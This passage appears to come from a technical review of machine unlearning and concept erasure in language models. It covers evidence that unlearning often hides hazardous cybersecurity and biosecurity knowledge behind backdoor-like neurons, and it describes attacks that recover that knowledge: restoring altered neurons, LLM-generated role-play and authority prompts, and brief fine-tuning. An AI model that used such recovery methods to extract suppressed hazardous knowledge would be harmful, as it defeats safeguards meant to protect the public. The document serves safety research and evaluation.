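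In October, Cammarata, who had helped to establish the older view, argued that the field had misread the main evidence for it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the messy late layers of the Inception model to ordinary flaws in its architecture. With later architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

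Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then studied a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a small number of more readable features. They found neurons to be just as sparse, meaning that explaining a given behaviour takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

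Some of this enthusiasm went beyond the evidence. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of a model's neurons, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model the 2023 project studied. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata agrees that the percentage depends on how strictly the term is defined, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

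Even if the 90% figure is right, a neuron with one job may be hard to remove without weakening other capabilities. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining messiness to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and comes to respond to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so a developer who deleted it might weaken the model's grasp of steam engines as well. Deleting a neuron also removes both of its poles, which may have unrelated jobs.

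Model size probably matters. Cammarata trained versions of the image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons. A small model might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, a developer could make finer cuts in a larger model, but Cammarata compared only how readable the neurons were and did not test removal.

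Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's experts, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. However, they chose the weakest activations afresh each time the model ran. The neurons switched off for one text couldn't be removed permanently, because other texts might need them. To remove a capability, a developer needs a fixed set of neurons that matters for the private subject and for little else. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one concept, and describe one that represents Colorado but occasionally tornadoes.

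*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on removal. It judges a neuron mainly by what it adds to the model's output rather than by what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. Judged by their output, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

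One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when the prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one easily understood function, but that function serves both private and public knowledge. A developer who deleted the neuron to remove knowledge of hacking would also delete part of the model's knowledge of the Bible.

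Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls the fact through several paths. The fact is readable but spread out, much like the ability in the two-weight model, so deleting the most obvious neuron would leave the other paths in place.

Removing a capability can fail even when the network is perfectly readable. In the network with two coin tosses from the previous section, each of the three hidden units had exactly one meaning, but switching off the private unit removed nothing because the other two could reproduce its value. Hindustan Times reports that Nanda has a similar worry about safety in general. It may be possible to understand part of what a neuron does, but it will be hard to guarantee a complete understanding, since a neuron may play a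 quite different role when it fires together with another. A partial understanding can be enough to predict a model's usual behaviour, but it isn't enough to claim that a capability has been removed, because the capability may survive in the part that isn't understood.

Shone and Dunlap don't seem to expect readable neurons to solve the problem of removal. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to examine models that other researchers had put through unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they think a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge completely if the list of data to remove leaves some of it out. They suggest separating such knowledge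 during training.

### Other ways to divide the weights

A removable part can be a set of directions in the weights rather than a set of neurons. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights by *curvature*, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. The average error rises steeply if many different texts depend on that direction, but hardly changes if only a few memorised passages do, which makes the direction flat. Removing the flat directions should therefore remove memorised text and spare whatever the model uses widely.

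The edited models recited much less memorised text, including passages that the researchers had not singled out. They also recited less of it than models treated with a recent unlearning method, and they predicted ordinary text more accurately. This is good evidence that ordinary training leaves some separable structure in the weights. But the edit made the models worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, although they could still reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given.

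Merullo and colleagues found a boundary between narrow and widely used computations, but a developer usually wants to separate private capabilities from the rest. A whistleblower's name and the capital of a small country may both depend on narrow directions, though only the name is private. General reasoning about biology may depend on widely used directions, and the developer may want to restrict some of that reasoning.

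*Parameter decomposition* looks for parts of any shape. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's weights as a sum of components. They train the components to reproduce the original network together, with only a few needed for each input and each one as simple as possible. On small artificial networks whose workings they already knew, the method recovered the right components, including some in superposition and some that spanned several layers.

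An ability can occupy many weights and still form a single component. In the two-weight model, the natural component is the pair (0.5, 0.5). Deleting the pair removes the ability completely, while deleting either weight alone removes only half of it. Spreading is therefore an obstacle that better tools might overcome. Sharing is harder to deal with. If some general ability also needed *y* = *x* and used the same two weights, deleting the pair would remove that ability too, however accurately the developer had identified the pair.

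## Does unlearning after training remove a capability or hide it?

The most closely studied unlearning methods seem mainly to hide a capability, leaving much of it in the weights. This is partly because their training objectives reward a change in how the model responds to certain texts, and training can produce that change without removing the underlying knowledge. More thorough methods exist, but they either need almost as much compute as training a new model or have withstood only modest attacks.

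### What the training rewards

An unlearning method starts from a trained model and two collections of text. The *forget set* covers what the model should lose, and the *retain set* covers what it should keep. Most methods minimise a sum of two loss terms, one for each set, and they differ mainly in how they treat the forget set.

*Gradient ascent* is the simplest. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, and so minimises

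log π(*y* | *x*),

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives response *y* to prompt *x*. This loss has no lowest value. Halving the probability always lowers it by about 0.69, whether the probability falls from 50% to 25% or from one in a million to one in two million. The training therefore keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the response, and Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, note that this can badly damage the abilities the model should keep. *Gradient difference*, which *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes as very common, adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

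*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. Let *r* be the response's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β),

where β is a positive constant. This loss does have a floor, because it approaches zero as *r* does. Each update equals the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2*r*^β/(1 + *r*^β), a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and each of the 20 tokens in a response has become ten times less likely. Then *r* is 10⁻²⁰, *r*^β is 0.01 and the factor is about 0.02, so the pushing has almost stopped. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO, and AltPO also rewards the model for giving a plausible alternative answer.

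*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) changes activations inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it together with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions test knowledge that correlates with hazardous abilities, and the team filtered out sensitive information before publishing them. RMU minimises

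‖*h*(*x*_F) − *cu*‖² + α‖*h*(*x*_R) − *h*₀(*x*_R)‖²,

averaged over forget texts *x*_F and retain texts *x*_R. Here *h* is the model's activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activation at the same layer, *u* is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α are constants. On forget texts, the later layers receive a meaningless signal. On other texts, they receive nearly what they did before. RMU lowered scores on WMDP while largely preserving general knowledge of biology and computer science.

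*Entropy maximisation* trains the model on forget-set text to maximise the entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ of its next-token probabilities *p*ᵢ. Entropy is greatest when every token is equally likely, which makes the prediction as uncertain as possible.

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve recent unlearning methods into three families. The first pushes the model's outputs away from the old ones, the second misdirects its internal representations, and the third trains it to reject questions on the unlearned subject.

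### How a model can pass without forgetting

All of these losses depend on the model's outputs, or on its activations at one layer, for the texts in the two sets. They don't depend on what else the network could compute. Suppose one part of a network computes the answer scores *a*(*x*), and another part, *t*(*x*), equals 1 when the text is about cybersecurity and 0 otherwise. Unlearning could produce a network whose output is

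(1 − *t*(*x*)) *a*(*x*) + *t*(*x*) *n*.

The network outputs *n* on cybersecurity texts and exactly its original output on everything else. If *n* gives every token the same score, the output has maximum entropy. If *n* makes the original response extremely unlikely, the network does well under gradient ascent and NPO. Using the same construction at an inner layer, with *n* equal to *cu*, gives RMU a loss of zero. In every case the network still computes *a*(*x*) in full, and forcing *t*(*x*) to 0 would restore it.

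Gradient descent may be more likely to hide knowledge than to erase it. A capable model probably already represents the subject of a text, so training only has to connect that representation to something that disrupts the model's output. Erasing the knowledge would take coordinated changes along all the paths through which the model recalls it.

Unlearning by entropy maximisation can hide a capability even more simply, by shrinking the model's scores for the answers without changing their order. Suppose a question has four options, and the original model scores them 4, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the right option a probability of about 95%. If unlearning divides every score by 100, that probability falls to 25.8% and the entropy reaches 99.99% of its maximum. The right option still ranks first, and multiplying the scores by 100 restores the original probabilities. A tester who sampled answers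 according to the model's new probabilities would measure accuracy barely above chance, but one who always took the top-ranked option would find no loss.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In a November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap looked for mechanisms of this kind in 23 publicly available models that other researchers had put through unlearning. They tested the models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. According to Infobae, accuracy on the standard test had fallen towards chance while general performance held up, which is the aim of unlearning.

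Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

This measurement alone doesn't prove that the models remembered the answers. A model with no training in cybersecurity could sometimes rank the right option first because the others were implausible or badly worded. But Shone and Dunlap also found that in the models produced by the methods that scored best on the standard test, certain neurons had become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text while staying weak on other text. This activity added noise that disrupted the calculation of the answer. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input, and it closely resembles the *t*(*x*) in the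 equation above.

By contrast, models trained with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method intended to resist later fine-tuning) seemed to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the end. The suppression was also less selective, harming performance on cybersecurity and other text alike.

The most convincing experiment restored neurons to their original state. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the group was a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons, and the recovery was partial. It is more likely that the altered neurons were interfering with knowledge stored elsewhere than that they held the knowledge themselves, though they may have held some of it. Roughly one neuron in ten thousand is very few to hold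 a model's knowledge of cybersecurity, especially since a model usually spreads even a single fact over many neurons.

Shone and Dunlap suspect that the tests favour methods that hide hazardous knowledge over methods that erase it. Erasing hazardous knowledge might also erase related harmless knowledge, which would lower scores on the general tests more than adding targeted noise would. A developer who picks the method with the best scores may therefore pick one that only hides the hazardous knowledge.

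In the other nine models, the right answer no longer ranked first on most of the relevant questions. This could mean that the knowledge was gone or that the suppression also affected the ranking. The study doesn't prove that complete removal is impossible. It covered only certain public models and didn't measure whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) found similar signs with a different method, which analyses how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and uses the result to monitor its activations. In three unlearned models, the method detected when the model encountered the "forgotten" subject 36% to 95% of the time, with few false alarms. A model that had simply lost the subject would be less likely to react to it so distinctively. The method also partly restored hazardous knowledge in a model treated with RMU.

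*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) gives stronger evidence that unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it. The researchers measured how unlearning shifts a model's internal activations, using different people from those whose facts the model was supposed to forget. When they corrected for that shift while the model ran, they recovered some of the forgotten information. The correction could not have contained the missing facts, so they must have come from the model.

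A model can stop answering questions about a fact without having lost it, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned one new fact after another until they could no longer answer questions about earlier ones. When the models had learned the facts from repeated statements, the forgotten facts kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability from the original training. When asked about a forgotten fact, the models often gave the newest fact instead.

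### Asking in a different way

Prompts alone can reveal some of this hidden knowledge, without access to the model's neurons. Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tried to recover forgotten facts this way using TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's training data.

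The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on information about all 200 authors, then applied four unlearning methods to remove what it had learned about two of them. A second language model wrote prompts to draw out the 40 answers meant to be forgotten, using eight styles such as role-play, claims of authority and sentences to complete. If a prompt failed, the second model rewrote it and tried again. A third model scored how much of the true answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

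| Method | Forget Quality | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |

The benchmark's standard score, *Forget Quality*, comes from a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference, but with only 40 questions it could easily miss one. SimNPO scored almost 1, yet prompts recovered forgotten information in about three-quarters of the attacks.

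Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which publicised the study on 30 November, describes this as a gap between appearing to forget and resisting recovery. The gap is probably real, but 84.3% overestimates how much the model remembered. Gupta and colleagues compare their results with a model that had unlearned nothing. A comparison with a model that had never read about the two authors matters more, because such a model would also succeed sometimes. In the example they print, SimNPO's model correctly answers that an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never heard of him might guess from his name.

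The scoring probably also inflates the result. One annotator checked ten responses and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak. The attacking model kept rewriting prompts that failed, and each retry was another chance for this kind of error.

Two results suggest that guessing doesn't explain every success. If the successes came only from guessable facts, the same questions should have leaked under every method. But leakage scores correlated only weakly between any two methods (−0.02 to 0.29), although errors by the judge would also weaken the correlations. Multiple-choice prompts, which should make guessing easiest, had the lowest success rate for every method, at 45% to 70%.

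Translating the questions without any further pressure revealed much less. Across seven languages, 33 of 1,116 responses (2.95%) counted as leaks. Gupta and colleagues caution against comparing the two rates directly because this test measured how many words a response shared with the reference answer. Only Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks, but if the references were in English, a correct answer in those scripts would have shared almost no words with them.

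The study also covered two methods that leave the weights unchanged and try to suppress the facts through the prompt or a few trained input vectors. Both failed the standard test once the number of authors to be forgotten rose to 20, with Forget Quality of 0.006 or less, so the researchers didn't attack them.

### Recovered or newly learned?

A successful recovery test doesn't always show that the knowledge was in the model before the test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that many tests add information to the model, which makes it hard to separate what was already there from what the test added. For example, a multiple-choice question contains the right answer, and a fine-tuning test supplies whole documents on the subject.

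*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar case against testing with soft tokens. A *soft token* is a list of numbers that the tester feeds into the model in place of a word and adjusts until the model gives the desired answer. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, ten soft tokens contain 40,960 adjustable numbers. That is more than enough to encode the answer, so the answer may come from the soft tokens rather than from anything the model still knows.

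An experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, shows that fine-tuning tests can mislead. They trained a model on 180 of TOFU's authors and left out the other 20. As a precaution, they applied unlearning methods to some facts about those 20, then fine-tuned the model on different facts about them. Its *extraction strength*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of an answer it can complete when given the beginning, rose on those facts from 0.112 to 0.326 after NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 after RMU. All of this gain was new learning, because the model had no earlier knowledge of these 20 authors to recover.

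To show that knowledge was hidden, a tester should fine-tune the unlearned model and a filtered baseline (a model trained from scratch without the private data) in the same way and see whether the unlearned model improves faster. Alternatively, the tester can fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the removed facts and test it on others that can't be inferred from them.

This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. In the case described earlier, fewer than ten training steps undid the unlearning of the Harry Potter books, and so few steps could hardly have taught a model the books from scratch. Anthropic likewise reports that a little fine-tuning restored knowledge that a post-hoc method had suppressed, in experiments comparing such methods with modular training. The experiment with other people's activations added no facts about the people the model was made to forget.

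Some developers could also reply that hiding a capability is enough for their purpose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) suggests applying unlearning to closed models before serving them, in case someone gets past the other safeguards. A provider that controls access to the weights can combine unlearning with filters and monitoring, so no single layer has to be perfect. But Gupta and colleagues used only prompts, so unlearning should not be the only protection, even in a hosted model.

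On the other hand, removing a fact may not be enough to make it unavailable. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can often infer an apparently erased fact from related facts it retains, even those it holds with low confidence. If someone removes the fact that a scientist works in Geneva but leaves the name and location of her laboratory, the model can still infer where she works. A filtered baseline trained on the laboratory's details could do the same, so the problem may be that the developer chose too small a forget set, not that unlearning failed.

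No accepted test yet settles these disputes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights and adapts to the method used. It concludes that existing results cannot certify that a model would withstand a determined attacker of this kind.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new one

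If the old weights still contain the knowledge, a developer can discard some or all of them and keep only the model's behaviour. Lee and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method and then used the result as a teacher. A student network with random starting weights learned to reproduce the teacher's next-token probabilities, by minimising

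Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to token *i*. The student learned the wanted abilities but largely failed to acquire the suppressed ones, and it was much harder to retrain in them than the teacher was. The teacher still had the suppressed knowledge in its weights, but the student saw only the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of a model's outputs from that of its weights. They trained one model that never saw the unwanted data, then trained the original model, which had the unwanted ability, to imitate it. The original model's outputs became very similar to those of a model that had never learned the ability, yet a little fine-tuning quickly brought the ability back. A model that started from random weights and learned from the same teacher did not regain the ability as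 quickly. So even when a model closely imitates one that never learned an ability, its outputs are poor evidence that the ability is gone if its starting weights contained it.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights before distillation by mixing them with random numbers:

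new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × random weights

The amount of noise, α, ranges from 0, where the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher, to 1, where it starts from scratch. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but it also destroys more of the general ability, so restoring that ability takes longer. On small language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining needs and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. It also made unlearning more robust on WMDP.

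This method suits a developer who already planned to distil a large model into a smaller one, since the unlearning step adds little compute. It is a poor way to handle removal requests, because a developer who got one request a month and repeated the process each time would use as much compute in a year as about seven to ten full training runs.

The method also depends on what the teacher's outputs reveal. In the example with four options, the teacher's probabilities were nearly equal, but the right option's was still slightly higher. A student that copied those probabilities closely enough could learn the ranking. Shone and Dunlap found such correct rankings in 14 models that appeared to have forgotten, so a developer would be wise to check the teacher's full probabilities, not only its accuracy, before distilling it. Leaving the private subject out of the distillation texts should also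 help.

Full distillation builds a second network and leaves the original unchanged. If it works, the new network lacks the capability, which is half of what extraction requires. But it doesn't produce a separate part that carries the capability and could be attached for authorised users, so the developer would have to keep the whole original model for them. UNDO with a moderate amount of noise is an intermediate case because the student inherits part of the old weights, but what it loses is destroyed, not stored separately. Distillation is therefore best understood as a form of retraining that takes less compute. It supports the view that a network can lack a capability and have nearly the same general abilities, but not that anyone can detach the capability from a network that already has it.

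### Making relearning harder

*Tamper resistance* methods start from the existing weights and aim to make later fine-tuning on the private subject slow or ineffective. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the model so that they fail. Another approach combines NPO with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which trains the model so that the suppression should survive even the most damaging small change to its weights.

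Li and colleagues argue that unlearning usually controls what a model does now, but not how readily it will learn. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of the error on the new data. For one small step, they prove that the gain in the forbidden ability is at most about

η × *L* × ‖*g*‖,

where η is the step size, *L* limits how fast the ability can change with the weights, and *g* is the part of the gradient that points along the directions affecting the ability. A model can perform badly on the forbidden subject and still have a large *g*. Their method, *gradient sealing*, tries to make *g* small.

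It uses a feature of the neurons in Llama and Qwen models. Each neuron has an internal gate, unrelated to authorisation, that computes a weighted sum *u* of its inputs and applies a smooth function, SiLU, to it. Any update to the gate's weights is proportional to the slope of SiLU at *u*, which is about 0.93 at *u* = 1, −0.03 at *u* = −5, and −0.0004 at *u* = −10. Once *u* is far enough below zero, training hardly changes the gate.

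The developer first makes a disposable copy of the model and briefly trains it on a sample of forbidden text, to see which gates' sums rise as it learns. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original model and trains it with an extra penalty:

max(0, *u* − τ)²,

averaged over the selected gates and the forbidden text, where τ is a negative threshold. The penalty pushes those sums below τ on forbidden text. Two further terms suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary abilities.

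Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected models on forbidden data that the defence had not used. The table shows WMDP accuracy after 125 updates and TOFU extraction strength, as a percentage, after five passes through the data. Lower is better for both.

| Test | No defence | Best other method | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | 65.36 | 34.83 (RMU) | 34.13 |
| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | 43.83 | 31.08 (NPO) | 30.23 |
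| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | 16.33 | 12.93 (ILU) | 12.40 |
| TOFU, Qwen3.5-9B | 90.92 | 92.90 (RMU) | 92.85 |

ILU, another method for making unlearning withstand fine-tuning, appeared to protect well on WMDP, but plain RMU did almost as well in biology. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is too small to show that ILU is better, because WMDP has about 1,300 biology questions and sampling alone gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points. RMU was slightly ahead on the other two biology measures. These results are some of the best evidence in favour of RMU, but the attack used only 150 updates of 16 examples each, and an attacker could train for much longer.

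On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest of the six models in the TOFU tests, gradient sealing gave no protection against unfamiliar data. It reduced extraction strength from 90.92 to 45.08 when the defence had trained on exactly the same facts as the attacker, but a developer can't expect to know an attacker's data in advance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the defence made things worse by one measure. The highest score an attacker could reach while keeping at least 90% of the model's ordinary usefulness was 53.68 without the defence and 86.17 with it.

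The seal is also incomplete. In Qwen3.5-2B, it reduced the average slope of the selected gates by only about 24% on forbidden text. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues completely blocked updates through the 10% of MLP neurons per layer that they expected to matter most. This reduced the gain in the forbidden ability by about 24%, so most of the learning happened through other parts of the model. The bound covers only a single small step, so it doesn't rule this out over many steps. Common training algorithms also rescale each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradient, so a small gradient doesn't guarantee a small change.

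Ordinary fine-tuning still worked in all three models that Li and colleagues checked, with final errors almost identical to those of unprotected models. This is an advantage of the method for developers of open-weight models, whose users want to adapt them. But even much stronger resistance to fine-tuning would not show that the knowledge was gone. Shone and Dunlap found that models treated with TAR, which was built to resist tampering, still seemed to compute the right answers in their middle layers.

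## Can private information be separated inside a trained model's hidden states?

A developer can make a small edit to a trained model's hidden states so that linear predictors provably gain nothing from them about a chosen concept. Hiding the concept from all predictors, including nonlinear ones, is much harder. Even if that worked completely, the weights that produce the hidden states would be unchanged.

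A *hidden state* is the list of activations at one layer, usually the residual stream at one token. Most of the methods below start with these activations, and some leave the weights unchanged.

### Linear erasure

Suppose each hidden state *x* comes with a label *z*, such as whether a biography describes a woman. A *linear predictor* guesses *z* from a weighted sum of the numbers in *x*, plus a constant. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when such a predictor is useless. The condition is

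Cov(*x*, *z*) = 0,

meaning that no number in the hidden state has any covariance with the label. For a label with two values, this is the same as saying that the average hidden state is identical for both.

The proof assumes a *convex* loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy. With a convex loss, the loss of an average prediction is at most the average loss of the separate predictions, so replacing every hidden state with the average for its class cannot increase a linear predictor's loss. If the class averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time and does no better than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also prove that if the averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant guess under cross-entropy.

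Their eraser, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), makes the averages equal. Let *δ* be the difference between the two class averages, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states. For a concept with two values, the general formula reduces to

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *δ* · [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*].

The fraction estimates how strongly *x* expresses the concept, and the formula subtracts that much of *δ*. Among all edits that multiply by a matrix and add a shift, this one makes the smallest mean squared change needed to bring the covariance to zero.

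A small example shows how LEACE can erase information with less change to the hidden state. Let *z* be −1 or +1 with equal probability, let *n* be independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the hidden state be (*z* + *n*, *n*). The obvious way to erase *z* is to set the first number to zero, which changes the state by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE uses the second number to identify the noise in the first, so it can subtract only *z*. This leaves (*n*, *n*), an average squared distance of 1 from the original state.

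Belrose and colleagues tried this on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies. After the edit, linear classifiers could predict the person's gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

Erasing a concept at one layer doesn't stop a later layer from computing it again, so Belrose and colleagues also developed *concept scrubbing*, which fits an eraser at every layer in turn. They used it to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. In Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the 2.66 expected from a predictor that uses only word frequencies. Parts of speech matter to almost every prediction, so these results are little evidence of how much scrubbing a narrower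 concept would raise the error. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only linear predictors. Suppose a hidden state contains one number, which is 0 when *z* = 0 and either −1 or +1, with equal probability, when *z* = 1. The number's average is zero for both values of *z*, so LEACE changes nothing. But its absolute value equals *z*, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. The MLP in a transformer's next layer can compute nonlinear functions of this kind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) both point out that nonlinear predictors can recover concepts after linear erasure.

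Even a linear classifier can sometimes be right more often than chance when the averages are equal, because accuracy is not a convex loss. For example, if the number is always 0 when *z* = 0, and is 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise when *z* = 1, its average is 0 for both labels. If the two labels are equally common, a classifier that answers "1" for anything below −0.5 is right 87.5% of the time.

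The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new data the averages will differ slightly, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples.

Their main result concerns concepts that tend to occur together. They wanted to share numerical representations of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung, without revealing which patients had a chest tube. In their hospital data, 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. A diagnostic score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise would therefore average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest, but linear erasure requires the two averages to be equal. If the eraser closes the gap by lowering the scores of images with tubes by 0.77, then among patients with the same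 diagnosis, a lower score reveals the tube. They prove that as long as the two labels are associated, any eraser that equalises the overall averages must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the tube linearly detectable within at least one diagnosis group.

The paper's method instead removes the differences within each diagnosis group and leaves in whatever the diagnosis itself implies about the tube. This recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE. The experiments used image models, but the theorem applies to any list of numbers, so a developer who wants to erase virology and keep biology should expect the same conflict.

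Stronger erasure methods also aim to stop nonlinear classifiers from recovering the erased information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) used several such classifiers to test earlier methods on BERT's representations of text. After the best of those methods, the classifiers could still predict gender or race 8 to 14 percentage points better than chance. The paper's own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce a measure of nonlinear dependence, and it lowered the classifiers' accuracy to about chance.

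Erasure also removed some useful information, but less with newer models than with BERT. With representations from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, accuracy at predicting professions fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues take this to mean that the loss depends partly on how a model arranges its information. This is encouraging for separation in larger models, although a few classifiers performing at chance doesn't prove that the targeted information is gone.

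There is also a limit that no method can beat. If an eraser turns *x* into *x*′ and removes all information about *z*, then

*I*(*x*′; *x*) ≤ *H*(*x* | *z*),

as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves for representations with finitely many values. The left side is the information that *x*′ keeps about *x*, and the right side is the uncertainty about *x* that remains for someone who already knows *z*. If the hidden state holds 10 bits and determines a concept worth 1 bit, at most 9 bits survive. One bit sounds cheap, but it may be a bit that general abilities need. In an experiment in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), quantities independent of the concept stayed almost perfectly recoverable after erasure, while a quantity entangled with it degraded more and more as the dependence grew.

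Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging other information in the hidden state, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the hidden state could hold the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it before removing it.

### Recovering a prompt from its hidden states

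Sometimes the private information is everything the user typed. Bell studies an attacker who obtains stored hidden states and tries to recover the text from them. One attack uses a separate 57-million-parameter network trained on pairs of texts and hidden states. Given each token's hidden state from the middle of GPT-2 Small, the network reconstructed 94% of 32-token passages exactly.

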